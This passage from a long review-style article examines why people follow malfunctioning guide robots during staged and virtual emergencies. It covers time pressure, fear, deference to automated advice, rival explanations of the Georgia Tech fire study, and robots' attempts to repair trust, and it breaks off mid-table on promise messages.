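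Ethics boards also limit how far experimenters can frighten or deceive participants. For their knife-attack experiment, Shipman and colleagues accepted only non-smokers who could jog 100 metres and had no stress-related illness. They had medical staff present and asked participants to consent again after learning the real purpose. On a campus, word that a fire is fake spreads quickly, so Wagner advises finishing the experiment within a few days and nights.

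Such safeguards are reasonable, but they exclude many of the people most at risk in a fire. Recruitment narrows the samples further. Shipman's participants were university students and staff, and most participants in the staged fire and the virtual reality robot study were students. Nursing home residents might respond to a robot differently.

Unannounced drills reach a wider range of people, but de Lama, González-Gaya and Sánchez-Lite (2020), in *An Experimental Test Proposal to Study Human Behaviour in Fires*, argue that these drills can't supply real data on behaviour. A likely reason, given in *The impact of security countermeasures on human behavior during active shooter incidents*, is that drills arouse too little emotion. People often take drills for tests, but many also assume that real alarms are false. A drill may therefore represent the first minutes of a fire fairly well and become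 less realistic from the point when people would have seen flames.

Headsets avoid the physical danger, but so many people in the Stockholm study struggled with the virtual doors that the researchers let them walk through closed ones. Some also had trouble reading the evacuation plan on the wall. In other experiments, Arias found that participants could be rude or aggressive toward virtual characters, which suggests that people are less polite in a headset. If politeness is one reason people follow a robot, a virtual robot may have less influence than a real one.

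The few comparisons with real fires suggest that virtual fires are better at showing what people are likely to do than how many will do it. In one of her experiments, Arias recreated a hotel room from the MGM Grand fire of 1980. Shipman and colleagues report that participants did much the same things as people did in the real fire, but not with the same frequency. In *Immersive virtual worlds* (2019), most people in a virtual fire first tried to leave the way they had come in, as most customers did in the Summerland fire.

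### Why the robot experiments disagree

Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people in their virtual shooting behaved much as people had in earlier real-world studies. Many people in both settings did follow a faulty robot, but the rates differed widely. The experiments also differed in many ways besides their equipment.

| Feature | Virtual office on a screen | Staged fire | Immersive VR |
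|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's presence | On a monitor | In the building | In person first, then virtual |
| Signs of danger | Written warning, 30-second limit | Alarm and artificial smoke | Gunfire and screams, or fire and smoke |
| Warning that an emergency might happen | None before the alarm | None | During consent |
| Alternatives | Marked exit about as far away, or the main entrance | Marked doorway used on the way in | Closer exits, or a place to hide |
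| Errors before the alarm | A detour through another room | Wrong room, two circles | Two wrong turns, which the robot admitted |
| Errors during the emergency | None | None in the main study | Bad directions, plus a wrong turn in the shooting |
| Reminder that any route was allowed | Yes | No | Yes |
| People who had a faulty tour | 58 | 13 | Probably about 200 |
| Followed after the faulty tour | 24% | 100% | 59% |

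Neither chance nor money can explain much of the difference between the staged fire and the virtual office. The staged fire had few participants, but its results still rule out a rate near 24%, and pay in the virtual office did not depend on the route participants took.

The difference between the staged fire and immersive VR is easier to explain, because the virtual robots led people toward visible danger and kept making mistakes during the emergency.

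The low rate in the virtual office is more puzzling, and another screen-based study shows that the screen alone doesn't explain it. Wagner compared a robot that leads people all the way out with robots posted at junctions. Some of the remote participants first had a tour with mistakes, and some saw a crowd running the other way during the emergency.

| Guidance during the emergency | Followed if the robot had made no mistakes | Followed if it had made mistakes |
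|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robots at junctions, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots at junctions, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

With no crowd, 60% of people followed a faulty robot that led the way, about the same as in immersive VR. Mistakes reduced that robot's number of followers by only a fifth, compared with about three-quarters when a crowd was running the other way. In the virtual office, where a clear sign pointed to another exit, the faulty tour reduced the number of followers by two-thirds.

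These figures suggest that a mistake matters most when people can see another option. The threshold calculation is consistent with this, because whether an unreliable robot is worth following depends on the alternative. In the staged fire, few people noticed the exit sign. The others may have stayed with a robot they doubted because nothing else caught their attention.

The Stockholm study provides some independent support. Among people with rooms near the stairs, far more looked at the signs for the lift lobby in the headset than in the real hotel. Arias and colleagues suggest that the virtual signs were brighter, or that people in headsets were less sure where they were and needed signs more. Either could make people more likely to notice an alternative exit in a simulation than in a real corridor.

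This explanation has two weaknesses. People in the staged fire had come in through the marked doorway a few minutes earlier, so they should have remembered it without a sign. In the virtual shooting, other characters escaped through nearby exits, which was an even clearer hint than a sign, yet participants still followed the robot 59% of the time across the shooting and the fire combined. If visible alternatives matter this much, fewer people should have followed the robot in the shooting than in the fire. The researchers could check this with data they already have.

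The virtual office also differed in ways unrelated to exits. For example, participants answered a question about the robot's performance just before the alarm, and the robot was not in the room with them. Because these features changed together, comparing the existing studies cannot show how much each one contributed.

An experiment could separate them by using the same building, robot and script in every condition. Researchers would randomly assign people to a screen, a headset or the real corridor, have the robot malfunction on half of the tours, and make the alternative exit either conspicuous or easy to miss. The robot would always point to a safe exit, so the corridor version would be no more dangerous than the original staged fire.

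Suppose that a faulty tour lowers following from 71% to 24% when the other exit is conspicuous, as in the virtual office, but only from 95% to 85% when it is easy to miss. The drops are 47 and 10 points, a difference of 37. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.563 / 0.37² ≈ 32,

where 0.563 is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four rates and *p* here is the share who follow. Each setting would need about 130 people, roughly as many as Wagner's group has already put through physical evacuations.

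If a mistake made many more people stop following the robot when the other exit was conspicuous, and this held in all three settings, the exit's visibility would explain much of the disagreement. If people in the corridor still followed the faulty robot past an obvious exit, its physical presence or the sense of danger would more likely be the cause. Another group could then follow the same robot in the same corridor during an announced drill, with no smoke and no reason to be afraid.

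## What time pressure and danger do to deference

People in a fire are short of time and may be frightened, and either could make them more willing to follow a robot. The evacuation experiments mostly can't separate these effects, because they compared different robots or tours within much the same emergency. Psychologists have varied time and stakes directly in laboratory tasks such as searching X-rays for weapons, where a computer recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Researchers have proposed that pressure might make people defer because they have less time to check the advice, fear narrows their attention, they doubt their own judgement, or they are relieved to share the responsibility.

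### Less time to check the advice

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

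Rice and Keller published a similar finding the same year. According to a follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while operators in a hurry complied and did at least as well as the aid. The follow-up found less benefit from time pressure when the targets were easy to see.

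Compliance can also continue after time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid. Visitors to a building usually meet a guide robot in calm conditions before an emergency, which is the reverse of the order in this study.

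Two later experiments on luggage screening give less support to the idea that haste increases reliance. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure made decisions worse both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure made decisions worse only for people working without the aid. A robot waiting outside a meeting room gives its advice before the visitor has looked for an exit, so its advice may do little to offset the effects of haste.

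Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, analysed data from 45 novices who had either 5 or 10 seconds per image. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, but the shorter limit did not make participants depend more on the screening aid. The researchers point out that earlier studies used much tighter limits. The aid was also right only 85% of the time, and participants did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to depend on it.

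Experts may be affected too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. Half the images had a time limit. If *I* is the expert's first estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *F* the final estimate, the researchers measured reliance as

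|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. An expert who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 60% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. On average, the experts relied significantly more on the AI when they had a time limit.

Some of that increase may be ordinary inconsistency rather than reliance, because the measure counts any change between the two sessions, and haste could easily make people less consistent. But in a separate statistical model, the AI's prediction also carried more weight under time pressure. Wrong predictions overturned correct judgements in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. This happened no more often under time pressure, although the resulting errors were larger.

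Time pressure seems to increase reliance in some tasks, but it can't explain why more people followed the robot in the staged fire than in the on-screen virtual office, because the virtual office had a 30-second limit and the staged fire had no countdown.

### Attention narrowed by fear

A frightened person may focus on whatever is most prominent, such as a robot with lights and waving arms, and miss a nearby exit sign. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress shifts people from deliberate to intuitive decisions, which could lead them to rely on a machine when they shouldn't.

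The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. In 70% of the images that contained a weapon, the weapon was in the same quarter of the image. People with ten seconds to search were equally accurate wherever it was, but people with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was outside that quarter. Time pressure apparently made people search where they expected to find a weapon and miss weapons elsewhere.

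This resembles the staged fire, where most participants missed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot. But the luggage screeners were hurried, not frightened, and a brightly lit robot might also hold people's attention in a calm corridor. Researchers could test the explanation by using eye-tracking headsets to compare where people look during an emergency and during an ordinary tour of the same building.

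### Doubt about one's own judgement

Anxiety may make people defer by lowering their confidence. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on temporary anxiety by Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, who reported that anxious people seek more advice and are worse at telling good advice from bad. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after a misconduct investigation into other papers. She denies wrongdoing, but the finding needs support from independent research.

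Some support comes from a 2024 study by Holbrook and colleagues, which tested threat identification rather than evacuation. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been an enemy or an ally, received a robot's opinion, confirmed or changed their answer, and decided whether to fire a missile.

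The robot told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real.

| Measure | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot gave its opinion | 72% | 65% |
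| Reversed their judgement when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Initial confidence when they then kept their answer | 66 out of 100 | 67 out of 100 |
| Initial confidence when they then reversed it | 49 out of 100 | 50 out of 100 |

UC Merced reports that the robot changed the minds of about two-thirds of people, but the study measured the percentage of judgements that changed, not the percentage of people who changed them. One participant could have deferred to the robot every time and another never.

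People deferred more often when they were less sure, as the confidence explanation predicts. However, the researchers measured confidence but did not vary it, and people who are generally unsure of themselves may be more compliant for other reasons. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathologists, who relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone.

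Reversing an uncertain judgement can be reasonable. Suppose a participant is right with probability *q*, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the robot is

*r*(1 − *q*) / [*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)],

which is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *q*. A participant should therefore switch if they think the robot is better at the task than they are. Online participants did think so, rating the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. But the robot was guessing, so *r* was 0.5. For someone who was right 72% of the time, the robot would have been right in only 28% of their disagreements. The mistake was to overestimate the robot, which is one of the two forms of overtrust.

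A visitor to an unfamiliar building may have similar doubts about finding another exit, but less reason to doubt the way they came in. Participants in the drone task also had no time limit and were in no danger, unlike people escaping a fire. Nobody told them whether the robot's answers were right, so the experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine whose reliability they don't know, but not whether they would still defer after seeing it fail.

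In the laboratory, half the participants had a life-sized robot in the room and half saw it projected on a screen, with no detectable difference in how often they deferred to it. Physical presence may matter more when a robot has to lead someone down a corridor than when it comments on a picture.

### Relief at sharing responsibility

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in risky situations may be glad to have a robot to share the blame with if things go badly. Psychologists call this "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency to feel less responsible when others are present. If it applies to robots, we would expect people to defer more as the consequences of a mistake get more serious.

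Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested the effect of stakes by having 52 online participants diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of computer-generated creatures. For one group, the disease was mild and good performance earned a £1.50 bonus. For the other, it was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus required higher accuracy. Everyone judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

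Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more careful. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group, but they were no more accurate overall and made more errors when the AI was wrong. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 33% of the time under high stakes and 42% under low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

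Longer thought also helped only the low-stakes group. There, taking one standard deviation longer over a decision roughly tripled the odds that a participant would keep a correct answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). Under high stakes, Johnson's model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives

3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1.

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. These estimates suggest that extra thinking time stopped helping high-stakes participants resist wrong advice, whereas Johnson describes them as deferring more to it the longer they thought.

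Johnson offers diffusion of responsibility as one possible explanation, but the experiment did not measure how responsible people felt. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so it is also unclear how much they differed in how serious they thought the task was. A more direct test would be to tell some participants that they alone would be blamed for a mistake, and others that whoever built the AI would be blamed.

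### Trust from before the emergency

How people respond under pressure may also depend on how much they already trust the machine. Ullrich and colleagues studied how that trust develops by asking 110 people to imagine spending 28 days on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, they chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant chose the jungle trip on all three.

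Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.8 after three weeks, while checks fell from 3.2 a week to 2.3. By the end, 58% of the cats had died. Checking every third day also works out to about 2.3 checks a week and would have caught the failure in time, so many participants must have gone longer between checks.

Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot failing to prepare the food properly, while others watched it succeed. Initial trust was 3.5 in the first group and 6.5 in the second, but after a week of good performance it was 6.8 and 7.6. An early failure may therefore matter little to office workers who have since watched a robot do its job for months. Evacuation experiments could underestimate how many of these workers would follow the robot, because participants have usually known it for only a few minutes. When the food-preparation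 robot failed in the fourth week, average trust fell to 3.4, so people still reacted to new errors despite its good record.

Xu and Howard (2020), in *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, had people drive around a simulated college campus and make a series of time-limited decisions with guidance from an AI agent. An early mistake by the agent significantly affected people's trust, and decisions followed a similar pattern online and in person. Xu (2022), in *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, built a model that could predict when people would take a robot's advice, but it became less accurate when the robot made mistakes. Neither study set out to compare hurried with unhurried people, so they don't show whether a time limit makes an error more or less damaging.

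### When danger makes people more cautious

High stakes can also reduce deference. In the drone task, people who had first identified a target as an ally were less likely to change their minds when the robot disagreed than people who had first identified an enemy. Switching from ally to enemy could mean killing a civilian, and Holbrook and colleagues interpret the difference as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

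Danger could make evacuees more welcoming of a guide, but it could also make them less willing to follow one toward visible flames or gunfire, which is where the robots in immersive virtual reality led people.

None of these experiments varied the danger while keeping the same robot in the same building. The on-screen mazes come closest. Fewer people chose the robot when imaginary survival was at stake than when a cash bonus was, but Robinette and colleagues also changed the robot, the time limit and the instructions. Comparing a staged fire with an announced drill in the same corridor would be a better test if researchers also measured how frightened people were.

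## Rival explanations for following a visibly broken robot

Time pressure and danger may make people more willing to defer, but they don't explain why anyone would defer to a robot that had just led them in circles. Robinette and his colleagues suggested several reasons in 2016, and people who read about the staged fire online soon added more. Following the robot was a mistake under some of these explanations, and a sensible choice or a side effect of taking part in an experiment under others.

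### A bad tour guide might be a good emergency guide

In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), the security specialist Bruce Schneier wondered whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. His readers, many of them using pseudonyms, criticized the experiment itself, as did commenters on Slashdot's *People Will Follow a Robot In an Emergency*. Some had apparently seen only a summary of the study, but several of their arguments are sound.

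One of Schneier's readers, posting as Daniel, noted that the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Daniel argued that taking visitors to a meeting room was not its main job, so doing that badly was no reason to expect it to fail in a fire. Daniel thought a proper test would have had the robot mislead people in one emergency and then offer to guide them in another.

Another reader, boog, replied that both jobs consist of taking people from one place to another, and that someone whose robot had spilled iced water on them would not confidently ask it for hot coffee. A third reader asked whether the robot was supposed to switch to a better route-finding program when the alarm went off.

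Whether the robot's earlier mistake was a good reason to distrust it in an evacuation depends on what caused the mistake. A robot with a faulty map would probably also get lost on the way to an exit, but one that staff had sent to the wrong room might still guide people out correctly. Participants only saw the robot enter the wrong room and move in circles, so they couldn't tell the cause.

Georgia Tech's screen-based studies come close to the test Daniel wanted. The robot first failed during an emergency in the survival maze, and during an ordinary tour in the virtual office. Each failure lowered the share of people who then relied on the robot by 47 percentage points, compared with a robot that had done well. The exact match is a coincidence, because the studies offered people different alternatives, but people at a screen were clearly less likely to rely on a robot in an emergency after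 it had led a tour badly.

Ullrich and colleagues describe an "inappropriate generalization" that can produce too much trust or too little. People trust a machine too much when they assume that because it works in one situation it will work in another, and too little when they assume that one failure makes it useless in general.

### How much one mistake should count

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this dispute. To keep it simple, a "reliable" robot is one that will guide the visitor well in a fire, and an "unreliable" robot is one that won't. Suppose the visitor starts out 90% sure that the robot is reliable. A reliable robot makes a mistake on the tour with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one with probability 0.8. After one mistake, the visitor's belief that the robot is reliable should be

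(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

In the corridor example, where the known exit was 60 seconds away, following the robot was the better choice only if the visitor's belief in the robot was above 0.86. The visitor should therefore take the known exit. A second, independent mistake by the robot would lower that belief to 0.36.

Suppose the mistake on the tour is unrelated to how the robot performs in emergencies, so reliable and unreliable robots are equally likely to make it. The visitor's belief that the robot is reliable stays at 0.9, and following it is reasonable. Whether the visitor is overtrusting the robot therefore depends on how well the mistake predicts the robot's performance in an emergency.

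Most visitors would be unsure about that. Let *s* be the probability they give to the idea that the tour and the evacuation depend on the same map and software. If they do, the belief should fall to 0.69, and if they don't, it should stay at 0.9. The average, weighted by *s*, is

0.69*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*) = 0.9 − 0.21*s*,

which stays above 0.86 only if *s* is below about 0.2. So with these figures, it isn't enough for Daniel's argument that the two jobs *might* be separate. The visitor would have to be about 80% sure that they were.

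Smoke more easily justifies following the robot. Several of Schneier's readers doubted that the known exit was an attractive choice, and one, David E., noted that people learn all their lives not to walk into smoke. At a belief of 0.69, following loses the equivalent of about 106 seconds on average. If smoke makes the known route seem worse by more than that, following is the better choice even for someone who counts the mistake in full. This seems a stronger defence of the participants than the tour-guide argument, because they could see the smoke but had to guess about the software.

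### The researchers' replies

Robinette and his co-workers had partly anticipated Daniel's objection. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, they call the tour "a related task" and find it concerning that participants still believed in the robot's stated purpose. The passage doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how closely the tasks are related. Robinette also told Daily Dot that he wanted to find out whether students would still trust the robot if nothing identified it as an emergency robot.

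The immersive virtual reality experiment that Holbrook and colleagues published in 2023 partly provided that test. The robots introduced themselves as guides to proposed campus buildings and gave the tours badly. Since giving tours was their job, it is harder to argue that participants excused these mistakes by assuming the robots were really built for emergencies. The robots also kept giving bad advice after the simulated shooting began.

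Roger, one of Schneier's readers, argued that visitors who had been through a confusing tour of an unfamiliar building would not know where the front door was. That can't explain the virtual reality results, because those participants passed exits that the robot had told them they could use.

A reader called Jon argued that people who saw the robot break down could have assumed it had since been repaired, because a member of staff had stepped in. This applies to only a few of the Georgia Tech participants, and the staff member's remark that the robot was "broken again" suggested that repairs didn't last. In the virtual experiment, nobody stepped in. The robot said it was lost and eventually found the room by itself, which may have reassured some people.

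The published design of the virtual experiment still has no human guide, so it cannot test whether people would follow a person who made the same mistakes as the robot. Jon wanted a control group for this comparison, and a Slashdot commenter predicted that most people would follow someone in a "fire marshal" vest even if the marshal seemed like an idiot.

### Authority or better information

The Georgia Tech Research Institute said the robot may have become an "authority figure" in the emergency. Roger objected that "authority" has two meanings. A guide can have authority because people feel they ought to obey it, or because it has information they lack. People who follow out of obligation should keep following when the directions look bad, while people who follow for information should stop once they can see that the information is wrong.

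Slashdot commenters explained the behaviour as obedience and compared the staged fire to Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many people gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But Milgram's experimenter sat in the room and urged people on when they hesitated. In the staged fire, the robot only pointed, and nobody urged participants to follow it. Wagner describes a typical procedure in later evacuation experiments that applies even less pressure, with the robot asking people whether they would like to follow it. By contrast, according to 홍, the virtual reality robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it.

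If robots have a special authority, it is weaker than a crowd's. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated emergency in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. When the robot gave no explanation, 78% of participants followed the crowd. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) also acknowledges that evacuees may follow other people more readily than a robot. But a crowd has the advantage of numbers, so neither source shows how a robot would compare with one person giving directions.

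The explanation that people followed the robot because they thought it had better information rests mainly on what participants said after the staged fire. Their reasons were that the robot knew more than they did or that nobody would program it to mislead them. Wagner said in CBS News' *In emergencies, people place too much trust in robots* that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do".

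Several critics thought it was reasonable for participants to assume that the robot had information they lacked. A Slashdot commenter said they had every reason to think it had information about a blocked route or a shortcut. One of Schneier's readers suggested that it might have detected flames behind the marked exit. Another, Chelloveck, compared the robot to an electronic road sign, which drivers trust over a fixed sign because someone can update it. Chelloveck thought a flashing sign reading "THIS WAY" would have worked just as well as the robot.

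Participants who reasoned that nobody would program a robot to mislead them may have judged its makers' intentions instead of its competence. A wrong turn on the tour was evidence that the robot worked badly, but it gave them almost no reason to doubt those intentions. They could therefore have overtrusted the robot even if they noticed every mistake.

Nayyar and colleagues found that messages from the robot made people more likely to follow it, even when the messages contained no useful information. This is hard to explain if people follow robots because they think the robots have better information. Obedience explains it better, although an empty message could also suggest that the robot has a reason for what it is doing, or draw people's attention to it.

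### Obedience to the experimenter, politeness and unfinished tasks

Participants may have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told participants to follow it. Roger had watched a video of the tour in which a young man followed the robot around in tight circles. The young man could hardly have believed that this was the way to the conference room, so he was probably doing what the study seemed to require. If so, he was willing to go along with the robot well before there was any smoke.

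Participants might also follow the robot out of habit, without thinking about the researchers. Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) argue that being guided by a robot is something people organise step by step, using practices they share with other people. A participant who has spent several minutes as a follower might resume that role when the robot reappears, without considering how it performed earlier.

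If people follow the robot out of habit or obedience to the experimenter, fewer should follow when researchers break the habit and remind them that they can leave. Holbrook and colleagues did both. Their robot told participants that any exit would do, and it let them lead while they explored the first building and on the way out. In the emergency, 59% still went with the robot. The researchers have not reported how many would have followed without these precautions, so obedience to the experimenter could account for some of the 59% and for more of the result at Georgia Tech.

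Robinette and his co-workers also suggested politeness as an explanation. This fits with people following the humanoid more often, since they presumably feel more need to be polite to a robot that resembles a person. UC Merced reports that participants in Holbrook's laboratory often treat robots as social partners. But the Georgia Tech robot looked nothing like a person, and all 26 people who met it in the hallway followed it. If politeness explains that result, they were probably being polite to the researchers. Ayaz and colleagues found that mistakes make people warier of expressive humanoids, so politeness toward a humanlike robot may not last once it makes mistakes.

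### The most visible thing in the corridor

Some people may have followed the robot simply because they saw it first. Another of Schneier's readers, David Leppik, argued that people in an emergency fix on one thing, which is normally an exit sign but here was the robot. Roger thought the robot's design made this worse. In the video, the smoke cut visibility to a couple of feet, the lights on the robot's arms shone in people's faces, and its lower lamps lit the floor but left the walls dark.

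There is good support for the explanation that people follow a visibly broken robot because they don't notice another way out. Few participants in the staged fire noticed the exit sign. In Wagner's screen-based comparison, a faulty robot lost most of its followers when a crowd ran the other way. The crowd was a conspicuous alternative, but participants may also have thought its members knew where to go.

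Poor exit visibility is a harder explanation to apply to the virtual shooting, because characters fleeing through nearby exits should have drawn attention to those exits. Holbrook and colleagues planned to check whether the time people spent looking at the robot or at exit signs predicted whether they followed the robot. If followers looked at the exits and walked past them, poor visibility would not explain why they followed the robot.

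### Doubts about the danger

Another of Schneier's readers found it too convenient that an emergency robot first appeared just before an emergency. Participants who shared this suspicion might have followed the robot to complete the exercise. Participants' low ratings of the fire's realism support this explanation. Following the robot was not overtrust for anyone who correctly believed there was no fire.

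The virtual reality results don't rule out the possibility that participants were only playing along. Everyone whose robot switched itself off fled or hid, but people who were playing along would probably have done the same. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports matching exit choices in a headset and in a real building, but the choices would also match if neither group took the emergency seriously.

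### Three results that narrow the choice

The dark-room test at Georgia Tech is small but unusually informative because the robot's directions were visibly bad. Gizmodo reports that two of the six participants squeezed past a couch into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

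A Slashdot commenter dismissed the main result as uninteresting because following the robot was intelligent. The commenter would have been more impressed if people had stood still in the smoke because the robot wasn't moving, and the two who waited beside it nearly did that. The two who left also weaken Roger's argument that visitors couldn't have found another way out.

The table sets this result beside the virtual reality findings on the switched-off robot and on appearance.

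| Explanation | Robot switched off: everyone fled or hid | Humanoid 69%, less humanlike robot 49% | Dark room: two of six left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the robot's status | Consistent | Consistent if a humanlike robot seems more official | Fits the four who went in or waited |
| Belief that it knows more | Consistent | Consistent if a humanlike robot seems cleverer | Fits the two who left |
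| Tour was a different job | Not a test | Predicts no gap | Consistent, because this mistake came during the emergency |
| Obedience to the experimenter | Consistent | Predicts no gap | Fits the two who went in |
| Politeness or finishing the task | Consistent | Politeness predicts a gap, finishing the task does not | Fits the four who went in or waited |
| Most visible cue | Consistent if an inactive robot draws less attention | Consistent only if the humanoid was easier to see | Doesn't explain the two who left |
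| No belief in the danger | Weakened, but possible if people played along | Predicts no gap | Doesn't explain the two who left |

The switched-off robot eliminates very little, because nearly every explanation on the list agrees that the working robots drew people toward danger.

The difference in the robots' appearance is more useful for testing these explanations. Both robots had the same role in the same experiment, so a wish to obey the researchers or finish the task should have affected both groups equally. So should doubts about the danger and a tendency to discount what happened on the tour. None of these can explain why 20 percentage points more people followed the humanoid, though any of them could help explain why 49% followed the other robot.

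The dark room results are the best support for Daniel's objection. Nobody in the main study rejected the robot for getting lost on the tour, but two of six rejected it after it made a mistake during the fire, though they may have been judging the room rather than the robot. If mistakes made during an emergency are what count, Daniel can't use his argument to excuse the two who climbed into the room.

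The two strongest explanations are that people defer to the robot somewhat as they would to a person in charge, and that they assume it knows things it doesn't. The robot's visibility probably strengthens both tendencies. The explanations are compatible, and different participants may well have followed the robot for different reasons.

### The comparison that would decide

The best way to separate the explanations would be to keep the building and the emergency the same and change only the guide. Some participants would follow a member of staff, some a robot, and some electronic arrows on the walls. Each guide would first lead people to the wrong room, and in the emergency each would point away from the marked exit toward another safe exit. The arrows would have to be as bright and easy to see as the robot.

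If people followed the member of staff and the robot equally often but ignored the arrows, the most likely explanation would be that they defer to something like a person. If they followed the arrows as often as the robot, as Chelloveck expected, they would more likely be responding to any guide that seemed to have current information, or to whatever was most visible. Researchers could separate those two explanations by telling half the participants that the guide had no fire sensors. If nearly everyone followed each of the three guides, the cause might be the experiment itself. Researchers could test that by using a guide that belonged to the building and had no apparent connection to the study.

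People may follow a robot that made a mistake on a tour because they see guiding a tour and guiding an evacuation as separate jobs. To test this, another group of participants could see the robot make its first mistake in an earlier emergency instead. If only the emergency mistake made people less willing to follow the robot, they would be treating the two jobs as separate.

A study would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the two virtual robots (69% against 49%) at the usual 5% significance level. The basic comparison of three guides would therefore need around 270 people, slightly fewer than took part in the virtual reality study.

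## Apologies, promises and explanations after a robot's error

Refusing to follow a working robot can be as dangerous as following a broken one. In the virtual office, three-quarters of the people whose robot had taken a detour did not follow it in the emergency, although the exit it showed them was real. In the corridor example, people who follow a robot that is right 95% of the time get out in 34 seconds on average, compared with 60 by the exit they know. Someone who rejects that robot over a single wrong turn loses 26 seconds on average, and perhaps much more if the fire has reached the known exit.

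Researchers have looked for ways to restore people's trust after a robot makes an error, which they call "trust repair". In a 2023 World Economic Forum article, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan say this is worth studying because people who lose trust in a robot may never give it the chance to do better.

### What the robots said

After an error, a robot can apologize, promise to do better, explain what caused the error, or deny responsibility for it. It can also ignore the error and offer new information about the choice people face.

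| Message | Wording used in an experiment | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | Virtual office |
| Promise | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Virtual office |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." | Deliveries |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong." | Loading boxes |
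| Added information | "This exit is closer." | Virtual office |

The explanation comes from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025). The denial comes from an experiment in which, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, 164 people checked the work of a virtual robot that sometimes loaded the wrong box.

Some messages combine several of these types. In one apology on Wagner's slides, the robot adds, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." In another, it blames its programmers for a wrong map and says it now has the right one. In its longer explanation, the delivery robot blames a smudged lens and says a staff member has since cleaned it. In all three, the robot claims that the fault is gone. If that is true, it is a good reason to trust the robot again, unlike the apology itself, which doesn't improve the robot's directions.

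### Promises in the virtual office

Robinette and colleagues tested repair messages in the virtual office in 2015. They took the idea from research on trust between people, including an investment game in which players forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better. An apology without a promise had no effect in that game.

Some participants saw a message in a speech bubble above the robot right after its mistaken detour, when they reached the meeting room. Others saw it after the alarm, while they were choosing an exit. The later promise used "this time" instead of "next time". One group saw an empty bubble during the emergency, which tested whether the bubble alone would attract followers.

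| Tour | Message | When it appeared | Followed in the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Detour | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
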